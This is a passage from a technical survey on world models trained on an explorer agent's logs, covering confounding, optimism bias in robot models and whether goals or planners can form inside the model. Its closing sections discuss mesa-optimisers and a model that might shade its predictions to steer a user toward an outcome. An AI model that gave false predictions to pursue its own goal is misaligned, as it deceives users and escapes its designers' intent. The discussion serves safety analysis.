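This is called backdoor adjustment. Once the agent's intention z is known, the executed action gives no further evidence about what the agent saw. Every action must have some chance of following every z, so the agent must sometimes do something other than what it intended.

In the shooting example, suppose a coin flip between shooting and holding fire replaces one in ten of the explorer's actions. The explorer intends to shoot in 34% of moments, and an enemy is present in 79% of those. It intends to hold fire in the other 66%, and an enemy is present in 4.5% of those. These rates hold whichever action the explorer ends up taking, so the probability that an enemy is present for a shot that someone else chooses is 0.34 × 0.79 + 0.66 × 0.045, or 0.30.

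Rezende and colleagues also tested the correction in a three-dimensional maze where food appears at random on the left or the right. The agent that produced the data was good at finding the food. Sequences generated by the corrected model ended with food about half the time, which is the correct rate, while the uncorrected model showed food too often. In this test, z was the agent's list of action probabilities. When the researchers gave the corrected model the probabilities recorded on a real run, along with matching actions, it consistently produced food, so those probabilities must have contained information about where the food was.

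The averaging keeps the explorer's habits from distorting the predicted effects of actions, but it requires P(z | h), which predicts what the explorer would have intended. A designer who wants to discard the explorer therefore still deploys an imitation of it in the model's weights. In their tree search experiments, Rezende and colleagues could even reuse the agent's policy network for P(z | h).

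### Taking its own actions as evidence

A related error, which Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call a self-delusion, occurs when a model trained on someone else's behavior starts choosing actions itself. In the smallest example in *Shaking the foundations*, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trained on the expert's choices and their results has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then treats its own pick as if the expert had made it and predicts the prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half.

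Training only on outcomes does not solve the problem. A world model that takes the chosen box as input and predicts only its contents would still learn, from the same log, that every opened box contains the prize.

In a longer example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each other machine 10%. Before playing, the model gives every machine a 20% chance of being the best. If it picks machine 3 and counts the pick as evidence, machine 3's chance rises to 60%. If the machine then pays nothing, the chance falls only to 33%, which is still higher than before the pick, despite the loss. If the model instead treats the pick as an intervention, it updates only on the loss, and the chance falls from 20% to 8%.

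Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty picks for each method. The model settled on a wrong machine in two runs when picks were counted as evidence, but ended up favouring the best machine in all three when picks were treated as interventions.

In a footnote, they describe self-delusion as unrelated to observational confounding. In their examples, the full causal model of the game is available but the agent uses it incorrectly, whereas a confounded log may not contain the answer. A retained model could have both problems. Its training log might link shots to hidden enemies, and during a long session the model might treat each of the user's actions as further evidence about the surroundings.

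Ortega and colleagues' remedy, counterfactual teaching, requires an expert during training. The agent acts and the interaction continues from its action, while the expert reveals what it would have done and training penalizes the agent for not predicting it. They call learning an adaptive policy from a fixed log of demonstrations an open problem when the log omits what the expert knew. Even a log with every possible sequence of events would not be enough. In the explore-and-discard design, however, the designers have both the simulator and the explorer until the last step, so they can still collect data on actions that do not depend on the explorer's private information.

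The size of the effect depends on how much the observations reveal. Ortega and colleagues expect the delusion to be negligible if the observations already show nearly everything the expert acted on.

### An explorer that is too consistent

A model can also misjudge an action even when nothing is hidden. If the explorer always does the same thing in a given situation, the situation alone predicts the outcome, so the model can fit the log while ignoring the action. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes this as a world model degenerating into a predictor of what happens under the explorer's behavior. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) proves that when each situation occurs with only one action, some predictor that ignores actions fits the outcomes as well as any other. It adds that knowledge from related situations may still help the model predict the effects of actions it has not seen.

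Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022) show in *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* how a model can learn the reverse of an action's effect. A controller keeps a ball near a height of 62.5 by applying a push, a, of about (62.5 − y)/15, where y is the current height. The true next height is y + a plus some noise, so a larger upward push moves the ball higher. But because the controller is so consistent, y is always close to 62.5 − 15a, and the next height can be predicted almost as well by the formula 62.5 − 14a, in which a larger upward push moves the ball lower. A model trained in the ordinary way learned the reversed effect, even though the height was in its data.

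They found the same reversal on a food-delivery platform. Human experts raised couriers' allowances when few couriers were available, so high allowances went with low supply. A standard model fitted the records well but predicted that larger allowances would reduce supply. A planner using it would have cancelled all the allowances. Chen and colleagues' method, GALILEO, repeatedly gives more weight to transitions that the current model does not reproduce convincingly. This aims to approximate the data from whatever policy would expose the model's worst errors. GALILEO correctly learned that larger allowances increase supply, and its ranking of cases also agreed better with data from randomized trials.

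GALILEO assumes that the recorded state is complete and that every action has some chance of being taken in every state. If the experts had relied on something missing from the records, such as a weather forecast, reweighting the records might not recover the true effect of an action.

### What the remedies achieve

The table shows several remedies applied to the shooting example, where the correct answer is 0.30. A random action means shooting or holding fire with equal probability.

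| What the designers do | Model's probability of an enemy after a shot |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.79 |
| Make 10% of actions random | 0.72 |
| Make 50% of actions random | 0.50 |
| Make all actions random | 0.30 |
| Make 10% random and use the intended action as z | 0.30 |
| Weight by the explorer's own action probabilities | 0.30 |
| Weight by probabilities estimated from the model's inputs | 0.79 |

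A few random actions help little if the model can't distinguish them from the others. If the program marks them, they form a small randomized experiment. In 1,000 moments, about 50 shots would be random, with an enemy present for about 30% of them. Training only on the random actions would remove the bias but leave most of the log unused. An explorer that always acted at random would avoid this problem but would rarely reach the building's storeroom.

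The designers can use every shot if they weight each one by the inverse of the action probability the explorer recorded. A shot fired with no enemy present had a probability of 0.1, so it gets a weight of 10, while a shot at an enemy gets 1/0.9. The weighted counts are 700 shots without an enemy and 300 with one, which gives 0.30. The probabilities must come from the explorer itself. A network that estimated them from the model's inputs would assign every shot the same probability, 0.34, so the weights would be equal and the result would be the same as without weighting.

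Weighting can fail even when nothing is hidden. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulated control tasks, a standard weighting method worked when the random disturbances to the controller's actions had a range of at least 0.2, but failed when the range was 0.05 and the disturbances were infrequent.

Giving the model all the explorer's inputs removes the confounding. For GameNGen, this would mean adding the map to the recorded observations. The model would then have to predict the map as well, and the user would need to supply a map at the start of each session. It may be easier to restrict the explorer to the model's inputs, with a memory no longer than the model's. The explorer might then explore less well, but its actions could not depend on anything hidden from the model.

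A different approach is to give the world model information about the policy whose behavior it is predicting. *Policy-conditioned Environment Models are More Generalizable* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to summarize how a policy has acted so far and passes the summary to the world model. Part of the training objective rewards summaries from which another network can reconstruct the policy's actions. The aim is to use the model's limited capacity better, since a model of a robot can be less accurate about jumping while the robot is walking.

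They used these models to estimate how much reward various policies would earn on three simulated robots. The policy-conditioned model's average normalized error was 0.21, compared with 0.51 for an ordinary world model and 0.37 for an ordinary model with similar recurrent units. In a separate test on 11 policies absent from the training data, it also had smaller errors than the ordinary model, especially when the training data came from varied policies.

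These experiments did not involve hidden causes. In principle, the method could help with confounding if at least one explorer in the log acted without the hidden information. A model that had learned to recognize a random shooter would also have learned that this shooter's shots are unrelated to enemies, and would give 0.30. If every explorer in the log could see the enemies, the model would have no such example to learn from. The method also makes the retained model depend on information about particular policies, so a user whose early actions resemble the explorer's may get predictions suited to the explorer.

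### Testing with a different explorer

A direct check is to train the model on one explorer's log and test it on data from a second explorer that acts for different reasons. If the second explorer shoots at random, the model will predict an enemy after 79% of the shots, but one will appear after only 30%. The second explorer must not have the hidden information that the first one had. If it could also see the enemies and shot 80% of the time when one was present and 20% otherwise, an enemy would be present for 63% of its shots, and the test would miss most of the model's error.

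A different explorer also visits different places, where the model may fail because it lacks data. To rule this out, the designers can let the original explorer play and have a program replace its action with a random one at random moments. The situations are then still ones the model was trained on, and only the reason for the action changes. The comparison has to average over many states whose histories look the same to the model. Restoring one saved state many times is not enough, because in any single state the enemy is either there or not.

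The GALILEO experiments included a similar test. The researchers trained models of simulated robots on recordings of a mediocre policy, then tested them on recordings of an expert and of a mixture of policies. All the models fitted the mediocre policy's data well, but the standard models' errors on the other recordings grew as training continued. A designer who monitored only the mediocre policy's data would have kept training while the model got worse. Because the models received the robots' full state, the test shows the effects of a consistent policy and of limited coverage, but not of hidden information.

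Valevski and colleagues also trained a version of GameNGen on random play, which is a useful comparison because a random policy's shots do not depend on whether enemies are present. The published comparison measured only image quality, which barely changes when the model adds an enemy that should not be there. A more informative test would be to fire repeatedly down empty corridors in both models and in the real game, and count how often an enemy appears.

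## Does data gathered in pursuit of a goal make the model expect success?

An agent that is good at its task mostly records successes, so a world model trained on its log may predict success for actions that fail. Researchers call this optimism bias. It is the clearest measured effect of a data-gatherer's goal on a world model, because researchers can carry out the failing action and compare the result with the prediction. Most measurements come from robotics, where the training data usually shows people steering a robot arm through a task. In a typical error, the model predicts a video in which a cup rises with the gripper even though the gripper closed beside the cup.

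### How success becomes the default prediction

*World Models Dream of Success* gives a short mathematical account of how this can happen. Let x be the context, meaning the task and what the robot has observed so far, and suppose that every context in the log occurs with only one action, π(x). For any predictor f(x, a), define

h(x) = f(x, π(x))

The predictor h does not take the action as an input. It still matches f's prediction on every log entry, because the logged action was always π(x). The two therefore have the same training error. If nearly all the logged actions succeeded, h can predict success in those contexts whatever the robot does.

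The proposition allows such a fit but does not show that a trained network adopts it, since the network may still learn what the action does from related contexts. The condition of one action per context is also easy to meet. When the context includes a history of camera images, almost no context occurs twice, so nearly every log meets the condition, even one from a random explorer. In practice, it matters more whether similar contexts occur with different actions and different outcomes.

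Suppose 100 recordings start from scenes that look alike to the network. In 95 of them a firm grip lifts the cup, and in 5 a weak grip drops it. A predictor that ignores the grip does best by always giving a 95% chance of success, for an average loss of 0.20 (using natural logarithms). A predictor that uses the grip can bring the loss close to zero. The lowest average loss without using the grip would be 0.69, or log 2, with 50 firm grips and 50 weak ones, and zero with 100 firm grips. A second proposition in the same paper shows that, in the balanced case, every pair of one succeeding and one failing action from the same context adds at least 2 log 2 to the total loss of a predictor that ignores actions.

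Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, describe the bias as a product of two factors:

P̂(video | x, a) ∝ prior(video | x) · residual(video | x, a)

The prior favours whatever usually follows from the opening image, and the residual is what the action adds. If the prior makes success 19 times as likely as failure, and the action favours failure by only 4 to 1, the model still puts the odds of success at 4.75 to 1, a probability of about 83%. This is a hypothesis about what happens inside trained networks, not a measurement.

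### How often models predict a success that does not happen

*World Models Dream of Success* found actions that really fail by taking successful demonstrations of simulated tabletop tasks and altering the actions from some point onward. The alterations weakened the grip, released the object early or tilted the wrist, at several strengths. When the altered sequences were run in the simulator, 484 of the 1,680 failed and the other 1,196 still succeeded. Every failing sequence had a successful counterpart with the same start, the original demonstration.

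They tested Cosmos Policy, a network that outputs actions and predicts both future images and a value for eventual success. The released model gave a value above 0.5 to 79% of the failing sequences. Its average value barely differed between the succeeding actions (0.603) and the failing ones (0.601). They also edited recorded actions for a version of the model built for a two-armed robot. Freezing the actions, reversing their order or opening both grippers changed the predicted value by less than 0.01. They did not execute these edits, so this test shows that the predicted value is insensitive to actions, but not that the predictions were false.

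An insensitive model can also look pessimistic. On the LIBERO-10 task set, the model gave values of 0.5 or less to 97.5% of failing sequences and more than 99% of succeeding ones. This may be partly because the model learned its values with a discount of 1% for each step remaining before success. With that discount, even a certain success falls below 0.5 when it is 69 or more steps away. Whether a value passes a fixed threshold therefore depends partly on how long the task takes. The gap between the values of succeeding and failing actions can be measured without a threshold.

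Ctrl-World, a different model that predicts video, made similar errors with a physical robot arm. The researchers first adapted it to their laboratory using recordings of the arm successfully picking up and placing a cup. For 65 of 71 real failures, the predicted ending was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure, as measured by the distance between compressed images. This measure probably exaggerates the problem. On 15 other failures, 13 of the adapted model's predictions counted as successes by this measure, but only 8 did according to a majority of three human raters.

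Yang and colleagues compared 12 model configurations. Their failure-preservation score is the share of failure-inducing actions for which the model does not predict the usual success. Scores ranged from 12.8% to 87.2%, and the six configurations that receive motor commands scored between 12.8% and 48.7%. Some of the others scored higher, but they receive text instructions that describe the failure, such as one in which the robot "releases its grip prematurely". That description is easier to turn into a video of a dropped apple than a change in joint angles is.

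The scoring method makes the ranking even less reliable. An automated judge compares late frames from the model's predictions for the normal and the altered action. If the object is in the same place in most of the frames, the model counts as optimistic. A model that failed the task in both videos would therefore also count as optimistic, and a model whose videos vary erratically could count as faithful. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/39, so each is probably based on about 39 cases.

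Yang and colleagues also assume that their altered actions fail, without executing them. In the simulated tabletop tests, which used the same six kinds of alteration, 71% of the altered sequences succeeded. A weakened grip caused no failures in 56 attempts at a strength of 0.4, but 40 failures in 56 at 0.6. *MiraBench* uses a strength of 0.5 throughout, on a different robot. If some of its altered actions would have worked, models lost points for correctly predicting success.

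### Is the goal to blame?

Yang and colleagues compared a robot world model called DreamDojo before and after further training on successful demonstrations. In the smaller version, the share of normal tasks completed in the predicted videos rose from 14% to 92%, while failure preservation fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. In the larger version, task completion rose from 18% to 92%, and failure preservation stayed at 12.8%.

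The scores from before the extra training are hard to interpret, because a model that seldom completes a task has few successes to repeat. The later scores are clearer, with the smaller model predicting success for most normal actions and leaving the object in the same place as before for 77% of the failure-inducing ones. This supports the claim that training on data from successful attempts makes models overpredict success, but the evidence that further training made the bias worse comes from one model and roughly ten test cases.

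Including some failures in the data is not enough to prevent the problem. The official training data for the simulated tabletop tasks had 300 failed attempts among its 2,000 recordings, and Cosmos Policy was still insensitive to failing actions. If the failures happen in different scenes from the successes, a network can fit them without using the action, for instance by learning that tasks with a certain drawer often fail.

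Familiarity may also play a part. Of the 484 failing sequences in those tests, 431 were altered from demonstrations in the official data, and the other 53 came from three demonstrations outside it. The released model gave high values to about 86% of the first group and 26% of the second, perhaps because it reproduced the successful endings of recordings it had trained on. But three demonstrations are too few to rule out that the gap came from differences in the tasks and the kinds of failure.

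*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) changed how the data was gathered. A real robot arm could run for up to eight hours without supervision. A vision-language model received the camera image and wrote a short task, such as putting a carrot in a bowl. A policy that follows written instructions then attempted it. Unusual verbs and object descriptions often changed how this policy behaved, so the researchers included them to get more varied contacts with the objects. They kept failed attempts in the log.

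They then trained the same pretrained video model separately on three datasets: six hours of this robot play, six hours of human demonstrations, and human play, in which an operator handled the objects freely. They tested each version on 533 clips from more than 20 policies, with the clips grouped by what happened in them. The scores measure the perceptual distance between the predicted and real video, so lower is better.

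| Event in the clip | Human demonstrations | Human play | Robot play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.082 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.066 |
| Slide | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.077 |
| Slip | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.078 |
| Deformation | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.074 |

Compared with demonstrations, robot play reduced the distance by 2% for successes, 13% for slips, 14% for collisions and 18% for missed grasps. The gain on collisions is less certain than the others because it depends on the measure. By PSNR, the pixel-based score used for the game simulators, robot play was 0.5 dB better on missed grasps and 1.2 dB better on slips, but 0.1 dB worse on collisions. Yin and colleagues report that false success was the most common error of the models trained on human data.

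The test may slightly favour robot play, since 122 of the clips came from a policy in the same family as the one that gathered the robot play. Another 97 came from people, which should help the models trained on human data. Adding more robot play, up to 30 hours, improved most of the scores. Yin and colleagues also used their model to predict how often 18 policies would succeed on the real robot, and its predictions correlated with the real success rates at 0.88. Training on human play gave the worst predictions in that test, although the person had no set task. Yin and colleagues suspect that the varied behaviour in human play was too unlike that of the policies they were evaluating.

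The playing robot had a goal in every episode, the current instruction, so these results do not show that data gathered without a goal is better. Unlike in demonstrations, its goals changed constantly, it often failed to reach them, and nobody removed the failures. Whoever prepares a dataset decides whether to keep failed attempts, and Yang and colleagues note that robot datasets often leave them out. Optimism bias in robot models therefore comes partly from this selection and not only from the demonstrator's goal. In the explore-and-discard design, a program logs everything, so this source of bias is absent unless the designers filter out failures.

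Data from competent policies did not always make models less sensitive to actions. In Hansen and Wang's comparison of five policies, expert data gave about the same sensitivity as random data, and human data gave more. However, their score averages over ordinary play, while optimism bias concerns the few moments that determine success or failure.

Part of the bias is an ordinary gap in coverage, since a log of good grasps contains few missed ones. The bias is unusual in that the model consistently errs toward predicting success, because nearly all the similar recordings end with the cup in the air.

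### Teaching a model that actions can fail

If the problem is that the log rarely shows different actions with different outcomes in the same context, designers can add such cases. For CureWM, the method in *World Models Dream of Success*, the researchers recorded 242 altered demonstrations that were verified failures and 580 that still succeeded. They added these to the original data and continued training with the same network and objective. They compared the result with a baseline trained for the same number of extra steps on the original data alone, and tested on altered versions of other demonstrations.

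| Measure | Baseline | CureWM |
|---|---|---|
| Failing actions with a value above 0.5 | 79.6% | 30.2% |
| Average value of failing actions | 0.602 | 0.300 |
| Average value of their succeeding counterparts | 0.605 | 0.582 |
| Gap between the two averages | 0.003 | 0.282 |
| Chance that a success gets a higher value than a failure | 0.495 | 0.743 |
| False alarms (successes with a value of 0.5 or less) | 31% | 38% |

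The method mainly lowered the values of failing actions, as it should. Lowering all values equally would also have reduced optimism, but the gap would have stayed near zero. The rise in false alarms shows that the model also became somewhat more pessimistic in general. Most of that rise came from the tilted-wrist alteration, where false alarms went from 35% to 68%. The model now often gave tilted wrists low values even when the task succeeded.

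The 30.2% also comes from the best of four training runs; the worst gave 43.0%, and the average was 37.9%. Discrimination improved greatly for weak grips and early releases but not at all for shaking during contact. In two other sets of tasks, without any altered demonstrations in training, the chance of ranking a success above a failure rose from 0.52 to 0.63 and from 0.47 to 0.59. On LIBERO-10 it stayed close to 0.5.

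In a retained model that predicts observations, the value is an extra output that designers might well delete. The predicted images improved less than the values did. On a subset of 231 failures, the share with a high value fell from 73% to 28%, while the share whose predicted video resembled a success fell only from 56% to 45%. With tilted wrists, 82% of the videos still looked like successes, though most values had become low. A network can evidently learn to label an action as a failure and still predict video that shows it succeeding.

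#### Why ordinary failures helped less

Designers could also collect failures by letting a policy attempt the tasks. The researchers ran the released policy for 8,000 episodes, which produced 238 failures, most of them on two of the ten tasks. They matched 140 of these, task by task, with 140 failures from altered demonstrations, and trained one model on each set for the same number of steps. They also trained both models on the 580 altered successes.

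| Failures added to the original data | High values for failing actions | Average value, failing | Average value, succeeding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| The policy's own | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| From altered demonstrations | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The policy's own failures lowered the values of succeeding and failing actions almost equally. Measured by optimism alone, the model would seem to have improved by 12 percentage points, although it had learned very little about which actions fail. One explanation is that the policy's failures differed from its successes from the first step, so the action was not the only thing that could account for the different outcome. In an altered demonstration it is, because everything before the change is identical to a success.

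That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing. The test also used altered demonstrations, which favours the model trained on them. A model trained on the policy's failures might do better when tested on other policy failures.

Checking each outcome also mattered. When the researchers labelled every altered sequence as a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded, the model gave high values to only 10% of the failures in its training data, compared with 17% for CureWM. But its average value for succeeding actions fell to 0.147, and it gave high values to 58% of the held-out failures, compared with 30% for CureWM.

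#### The robot arm

On the physical arm, the repaired model was trained on 90 verified failures, 24 altered successes and 31 ordinary successes. The baseline was trained for the same number of steps on only the 31 ordinary successes. Two evaluations each used 15 failing sequences from new demonstrations. The baseline's predictions resembled a success in 27 of the 30 cases, and the repaired model's did in 10. Three human raters judged videos from the first evaluation and classified none of the repaired model's 15 predictions as successes. They also rated the model from before either round of extra training, which had produced the 8 apparent successes, but not the baseline.

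These results matter more for a retained world model than the tabletop values do because they concern predicted video, but they are limited. The repaired model had almost five times as many distinct recordings as the baseline. Adding only the 24 altered successes to the baseline left all 15 predictions in the first evaluation looking like successes, so extra recordings of successes were not enough. Repairing the model on the cup task also did not fix its predictions for picking up a cube. It needed failures from the cube task to improve there, and even then the improvement was small.

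#### Training without the true outcome

Executing altered actions requires a simulator or a robot. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *DreamTrue* by judging the predicted video instead. They altered the end point of recorded arm movements and had their world model generate the result. A second network, trained on human judgments of defects in generated videos, scored each prediction, and they used these scores to train the world model by reinforcement learning to produce fewer defects. The scoring network can penalize a video in which an object rises after the gripper misses it, even without a recording of the true outcome.

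Human annotators examined predictions for 160 altered actions and found that faulty interactions between robot and object fell from 48% to 6%. Part of this improvement reflects a poor starting point, since two of the other models in the comparison had rates of 16% and 7.5% without this training. Li and colleagues also used the model to predict the success rates of four policies in simulated two-armed tasks. Its average error was 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for a baseline. The baseline overestimated mainly the worst policies. A line fitted to its predictions gives 9% for a policy that never succeeds and about 100% for one that always does, which is the pattern optimism bias would produce.

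The score detects visible defects, so it can miss wrong outcomes that look realistic. If the gripper actually misses the handle by a few millimetres but the predicted video shows a clean grasp, the video has no visible defect to detect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reward physically incorrect videos that look plausible. The reward could also distort probabilities. Suppose a certain grasp works 60% of the time. Supervised training on recorded outcomes pushes the model toward predicting success and failure in a ratio of 60 to 40, but this reward does not, because videos of either outcome would look plausible.

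### What would a curious explorer's model expect?

Yin and colleagues considered exploring with a policy that seeks out situations where the world model is uncertain. They call this ideal in theory, but decided against it because they found it hard to run reliably. The reward would have to come from a video model that keeps changing as data arrives, which can make the robot's behaviour unstable. The model would also need frequent updates, and the changing reward would complicate monitoring and safety. Varied instructions require no reward design and produce behaviour closer to that of the policies the model will later have to predict. They still list data collection guided by uncertainty as future work.

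Most of these objections concern physical robots. A simulator can pause while the model trains, and a bad movement breaks nothing. The last objection still applies in simulation, because a curious explorer's behaviour may differ greatly from the behaviour a user asks about.

If a log of successes leads a model to predict success, a log gathered in pursuit of surprise might lead it to predict something unusual. This is an inference from the mechanism, not a result of the robot experiments. For example, Savov and colleagues' explorer sometimes waited for enemies to attack in *Smurfs*. Suppose an explorer waits in 95 of 100 such encounters and the enemy hits it each time, and it jumps away in the other 5 and escapes. A model that ignored the action would predict a hit with 95% probability even after a jump. This error has the same form as optimism bias, except that the model overestimates the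 chance of a bad outcome.

This effect may be weaker than optimism bias. A task reward is the same for the thousandth successful grasp as for the first, so it skews the data toward success for as long as collection lasts. A reward for disagreement fades once the model predicts the attack well. The explorer then has no reason to keep waiting, and later parts of the log may show other actions in the same situation. Surprising events also have no common appearance that a model could learn to expect everywhere, whereas success in a given task looks much the same every time. The effect should last longest where the reward does not fade, as when the explorer is rewarded for prediction error near random events.

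The available measurements are only loosely consistent with this. Data from curious explorers made models more sensitive to actions than random data did in Savov and colleagues' games, but not in Hansen and Wang's comparison. Both scores are averages over long stretches of play, so they could hide an error that occurs only at moments when the explorer nearly always did the same thing.

Researchers could test the model for a counterpart of optimism bias by restoring the simulator to states where the explorer strongly favored certain actions, then checking what the model predicts after actions the explorer seldom took. A biased model would overestimate the probability of the event the explorer used to seek there, even after actions that prevent it.

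## Can a planner or a goal form inside the model itself?

A model can overestimate the likelihood of events the explorer sought without having a goal of its own. Better data would correct many of these mistakes about the simulated world. A planner or a goal inside the model is a separate problem, because it could be present even in a model that predicts accurately.

### Describing a goal and pursuing one

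Suppose the explorer in the six-room building usually fetched the key before heading for the storeroom. A model that gives a 90% chance that the explorer will walk to the far end of the corridor next is predicting goal-directed behaviour. If someone moves the key, a good model's prediction changes too, because it depends on the explorer's plan rather than a fixed route. The model can make these predictions without favouring any outcome itself.

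A system pursues a goal when it selects its outputs for their effects. The retained model outputs only predictions, so it would be pursuing the key if it gave false predictions that led a user to fetch the key, for example by predicting a fire on every route except the one to the key.

Still, a description of a goal-directed policy, which does nothing on its own, becomes a working policy as soon as a program carries out the predicted actions. Most of the routes below put this kind of description into the model.

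### A model that predicts actions contains a policy

In the loop that Ha and Schmidhuber proposed for harder environments, the model predicts the controller's next action along with the next observation, the reward and whether the episode ends. Leaving out the reward and the ending, such a model learns

P(o′, a′ | h, a) = P(o′ | h, a) · P(a′ | h, a, o′)

The first factor is a world model and the second is a copy of the explorer's policy. A short program can run the copy without further training by repeatedly giving the model the latest image, sampling an action from the second factor and carrying it out.

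The same model can also choose actions for a goal the explorer didn't have. Say the explorer, standing in the corridor, turns left toward the key 20% of the time and right 80% of the time. It goes on to open the storeroom after 60% of left turns and 5% of right turns. Among the episodes in which the storeroom opens, the share that began with a left turn is

0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.75

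A program that queries the model for the action that usually precedes an open storeroom will therefore turn left 75% of the time, although the explorer turned left only 20% of the time. Ha and Schmidhuber's version also predicts reward, so a program could query it in the same way for actions that precede a high reward.

There is evidence that imitation captures an agent's general repertoire. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared a coding agent with a student model trained on its recorded work. The student used all of the teacher's action types and chose among them more predictably than the teacher did. It matched the teacher less closely in detail, and its runs shared only about a fifth of the teacher's tool signatures.

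A model that only receives actions as input isn't trained to predict them, so it has no action predictor to run. Ha and Schmidhuber used such a model in their own experiments. The same is true of the fine-tuned models in *How To Train Your World Model*, whose training loss covers only the words of the next observation. Correctly predicting the action in the preceding text would not lower that loss. Designers have to exclude the action from the loss deliberately, because ordinary language-model training penalizes errors on every word.

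An observation-only loss can still reward knowledge of the explorer's habits in two situations. One is confounding, where the explorer acts on information the model lacks. In the earlier shooting example, a model can conclude that 79% of shots have an enemy nearby only if its weights reflect how often the explorer shot with and without one. The other is a prediction that covers several steps when the user specifies only the first action, because the model has to assume the explorer would choose the rest. To prevent this, designers need to exclude actions from the loss, give the explorer no information that the model lacks, and require an action as input for every predicted step.

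### Encoders, value heads and whole networks

If the explorer and the world model share an encoder that the explorer's reward helped shape, the model's internal representation reflects what mattered for that reward, but this doesn't make the model pursue anything. A value head, which estimates how much reward is still to come, is closer to a goal because it ranks situations. Deleting the head removes the ranking, but if the representation still separates valuable situations from worthless ones, someone could train a new head from a few labelled examples.

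In *Cosmos Policy* (2026), researchers at NVIDIA and Stanford put everything in one network. They started with a model that generates video by removing noise from a sequence of frames, and inserted extra frames that encode other quantities. The sequence contains the robot's current joint positions and camera images, then a block of actions, the positions and images after those actions, and a value. What the network does depends on which frames the program fills in:

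- Given only the current situation, it generates actions and works as a policy.
- Given the situation and the actions, it predicts what the cameras will see and works as a world model.
- Given everything except the value, it works as a value function.

Half of each training batch is used for the first task, and a quarter for each of the other two. As a policy, the network completed 98.5% of a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. A designer who kept this network as a world model would still have the policy, since the network can be run as one by leaving the action frame blank.

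A short script also turns the network into a planner. The policy proposes several action sequences, the world model predicts the result of each three times, the value function scores every result five times, and the robot carries out the sequence with the best combined score. On two difficult tasks with a real two-armed robot, planning raised the average score by 12.5 points. The original network served as the policy, and a copy trained further on recorded attempts did the prediction and scoring. Deleting the original would not remove the policy, because 10% of the copy's extra training was still policy training.

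When acting and predicting share weights, changing one can change the other. *World Models Dream of Success*, the study that repaired optimistic robot models, gives an example from simulated kitchen tasks. The researchers trained a kitchen version of the network further on altered grasps to make its predictions respond more to the robot's actions. After 5,000 steps, the average gap between its values for original and altered actions had grown from 0.017 to 0.067. But its success at opening a drawer fell from 28 of 30 attempts to 17, and at closing double doors from 30 to 23. When they repeated the training without having the network imitate the failed actions, it opened the drawer 20 times and closed the doors 30 times, but the gap reached only 0.031. Longer training on the same grasps restored most of the lost success. The samples are small, and the difference between 17 and 20 drawer openings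 could be chance.

Designers can avoid sharing by building separate networks, blocking the gradients from reward and action outputs, or saving the predictor before adding those outputs. In a network like Cosmos Policy, they could train only the world-model task. Removing the additional prediction targets reduced the robot's success rate by 1.5 percentage points, but that experiment measured the policy. It did not measure how much accuracy a pure predictor would lose without policy training.

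### Other agents in the simulator

A world may contain other agents, whose behaviour appears in the model's observations. If a guard in the building locks the storeroom whenever the explorer picks up the key, the model has to predict what the guard will do. It may use a simple rule or represent what the guard is trying to prevent, and an observation-only loss favours whichever predicts better.

The clearest evidence that such models represent properties of players comes from chess. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network to predict the next character in records of real games. Its activations contained an estimate of the players' skill, which helps predict moves because strong and weak players play differently. Adding a "skill vector" to the activations raised that estimate and increased the network's win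 rate by up to 2.6 times. The network had learned to model players of different strengths, and the vector made it imitate a stronger one. Without the vector it also imitated weak players, which a drive to win would not explain.

The social environments in *How To Train Your World Model* bring this closer to the explore-and-discard design. In the negotiation game, a language model plays the explorer's partner, who has a private goal and a secret. In one scenario, the explorer wants to borrow $40 from a friend who is secretly saving for a large purchase. The world model is trained to predict the partner's next line, and to do that well it has to learn how someone guarding savings would talk. A user who types the explorer's side of the conversation and reads the model's predictions would then be negotiating with a working copy of the partner, even though the model was never trained to predict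 the explorer's actions.

The goals the model absorbs therefore depend on which characters are in the simulator. If the other characters are copies of the explorer, as when an agent trains by playing against itself, the observations include the explorer's behaviour. Deleting the explorer and masking its actions would not remove what the model learned from the copies.

Predictions that look accurate don't prove that a model represents other agents' aims. The monsters in Ha and Schmidhuber's model of Doom behaved convincingly enough for an agent to train against them. But the agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. The model had evidently learned how attacks usually look but had not reliably learned what causes them.

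Designers can block this route by leaving other agents out of the simulator or using simple scripted ones. But then the model learns nothing about how people respond to events, which users often want to know.

### Could training produce an optimiser?

In the routes described so far, the model copies a policy from someone or something in the data. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered whether training could produce a network with its own objective in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. An optimiser that arises through training is a "mesa-optimiser", and its objective may differ from the one its designers trained it on.

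The retained model could acquire a goal in this way only if the prediction task were hard enough for a search to do better than a collection of learned rules, and training found that search. The search would also have to aim at some state of the world instead of accurate prediction, and that aim would have to affect the model's outputs without making them so inaccurate that training removed the aim.

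Search could well be useful to a world model. After seeing three rooms of a new building, the model might search for the floor plan that best explains them, and to predict a planner, it might have to search for the planner's best route. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that learning to reason about people, who often act as optimisers, could produce machinery that a network can reuse for its own optimisation. But the model would use the floor-plan search to find an accurate explanation and the route search to predict someone else's behaviour, so neither would give it a preferred state of the world.

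A pure prediction loss also penalizes a model for shading its probabilities. If the corridor lamp lights 90% of the time, a model that says 0.9 has an average loss of

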